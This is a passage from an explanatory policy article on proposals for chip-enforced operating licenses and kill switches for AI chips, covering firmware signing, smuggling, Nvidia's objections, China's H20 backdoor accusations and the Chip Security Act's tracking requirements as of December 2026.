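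The manufacturer could also use its key to stop chips, by signing firmware that rejects valid permits. This would be harder on a large scale because owners of chips already in use would have to install the update, but the manufacturer could load the firmware on new chips before selling them.

The group could close this gap by requiring its own signature on firmware as well as the manufacturer's. The manufacturer would then need the group's approval before fixing an urgent security flaw. Chips already sold may have permanent startup code that checks only one signature, and an update couldn't make those chips check a second. New firmware can't remove the circuit-level check in Petrie's 2025 design, but the manufacturer designs the circuit too, so the other parties would have to inspect it.

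### Arguments for and against a kill switch

Supporters of operating licenses want export rules that still work after a chip has left the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Under Petrie's system, smugglers would have to keep submitting false applications to use their chips. If a random inspection found chips missing from a data center, the regulator could stop issuing permits for them.

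Some supporters also want to enforce limits on AI development. Petrie argues that regulators could delay permits for everyone if a laboratory discovered that a common way of training AI produced very dangerous systems. Countries that agreed on such limits might trust each other more if none of them could run its chips without the others' consent.

Permits might also help chipmakers. Petrie suggests that governments could let Nvidia sell to some customers whom export rules now exclude. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported AI chips, made a similar case for tracking in their original Senate text, arguing that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

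Nvidia opposes building anything of this kind into its chips. In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, the company argued that kill switches and backdoors create single points of failure. A backdoor is a hidden or deliberately built-in way around a system's protections. Nvidia's main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that let government agencies decrypt messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let criminals tamper with it, and Nvidia argued that the existence of a government backdoor was enough to undermine users' confidence.

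This is a strong argument against giving one organization a key that can stop every AI chip. It is weaker against threshold signing, since an attacker would have to compromise several parties. But sharing the key wouldn't help if a flaw in the chip's permit check let an attacker stop legitimate work. Petrie lists preventing such attacks as one of the design's security goals. Nvidia also already signs its chips' firmware with a key that their security depends on.

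Nvidia rejects comparisons between kill switches and features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those features. Its vGPU licensing is consistent with this position, since customers can avoid the license check by using whole GPUs. According to Wccftech, Nvidia has also said that neither it nor any remote actor can disable its GPUs. That statement describes the chips as Nvidia sells them, but if Petrie is right about the H100's security features, Nvidia could add a permit check through a firmware update.

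#### China and the H20

China has already accused Nvidia of building a secret switch into the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for Chinese data centers to comply with US export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about the alleged backdoor and that Nvidia denied one existed. Nvidia repeated its denial after the regulator summoned it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The regulator doesn't seem to have published evidence for the accusation.

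If only Washington could sign permits, the United States would openly have the power that China suspected it of secretly having over the H20. Even a Chinese company that intended to follow every rule would have a good reason to buy Chinese chips. Companies in friendly countries might too, if they thought a future American president could use permits as a bargaining tool.

Letting those countries vote on permits might reassure them. But unless the United States can block a permit alone, the other parties can approve chips over its objections, and an American official who cares mainly about smuggling would probably find that unacceptable.

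#### Surveillance and pressure at home

A government could also use permits against companies in its own country. Petrie's permit application could require the owner's identity, the chips' location and their purpose. Even without those details, the regulator would learn from regular renewals how many chips each company was using and when it was expanding. An official could delay permits for a company that had criticized the government, and the company might never be able to prove why.

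Splitting the signing key among several agencies wouldn't help much if they all answered to the same president. Chip owners would need legal protection too, such as fixed grounds for refusing a license and a court that could order a new one before the old one expired.

### What the law required in December 2026

People use the words "license" and "tracking" for several kinds of control, which have very different effects on a chip:

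| | Who decides | Effect of a refusal or failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Export license, a legal document | The US Commerce Department, before a sale or shipment | The transaction becomes illegal, but the chip still works |
| Location check | The chipmaker or a regulator, after the shipment | Investigators get a warning, but the chip still works |
| Operating license, enforced by the chip | Whoever controls the signing key, for as long as the chip is used | The chip stops or slows down |

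By early December 2026, the United States already had rules of the first kind, and Congress was close to requiring location checks or other ways of accounting for exported chips. The main bills before Congress did not require operating licenses.

Congressional leaders planned to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the leaders needed and that they expected to release the final text within days.

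The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act comes closest to a permit system, because it deals with chips after export.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June 2026 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would add a version to the defense bill and give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-center chips.

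Despite the name, this mechanism needn't involve the chip. Inspectors could visit the data center, or a trusted company could regularly certify that it still had every chip. The department could also accept a location check, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the answer takes *d* seconds, the chip can't be farther away than

300,000 × *d* / 2 kilometers.

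An answer after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That should be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

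A location check also can't detect remote use, because a chip used from another country still passes if it is where it is supposed to be. At a hearing on December 3, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

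The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had agreed privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

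Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the first deadline has grown from 180 days to a year, and that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to hide missing chips. The bill allows the Commerce Department to keep records of where chips are, but Rehman wants to require this because a future treaty could use those records. Rehman supports limits on AI and claims no legal expertise.

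#### No requirement for remote disabling

Huizenga's amendment specifically avoids directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, including geofencing, which would stop the chip outside an approved area. It also does not direct the department to require new hardware for location checks or to apply the rules to chips in the United States. A system meant to limit AI training worldwide would have to cover American data centers too.

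The amendment doesn't ban kill switches either, and it leaves the department's other legal powers intact. The department could waive the tracking rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and it had exhausted its other options.

Nvidia is introducing its own tracking requirement. On November 30, 2026, it said that companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It didn't give a start date. Nvidia originally presented its fleet software as optional and said it could read information about GPUs but not change how they worked. In 2025, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with optional features that users control. The software will no longer be such a feature for these customers.

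A failed location check under Huizenga's amendment could lead to a report to the Commerce Department, but the chip would keep running while officials investigated. To turn the check into an operating license, a chipmaker would have to design the chip to stop running unless it had signed proof that it had recently passed. The government would then have to decide who could sign that proof.
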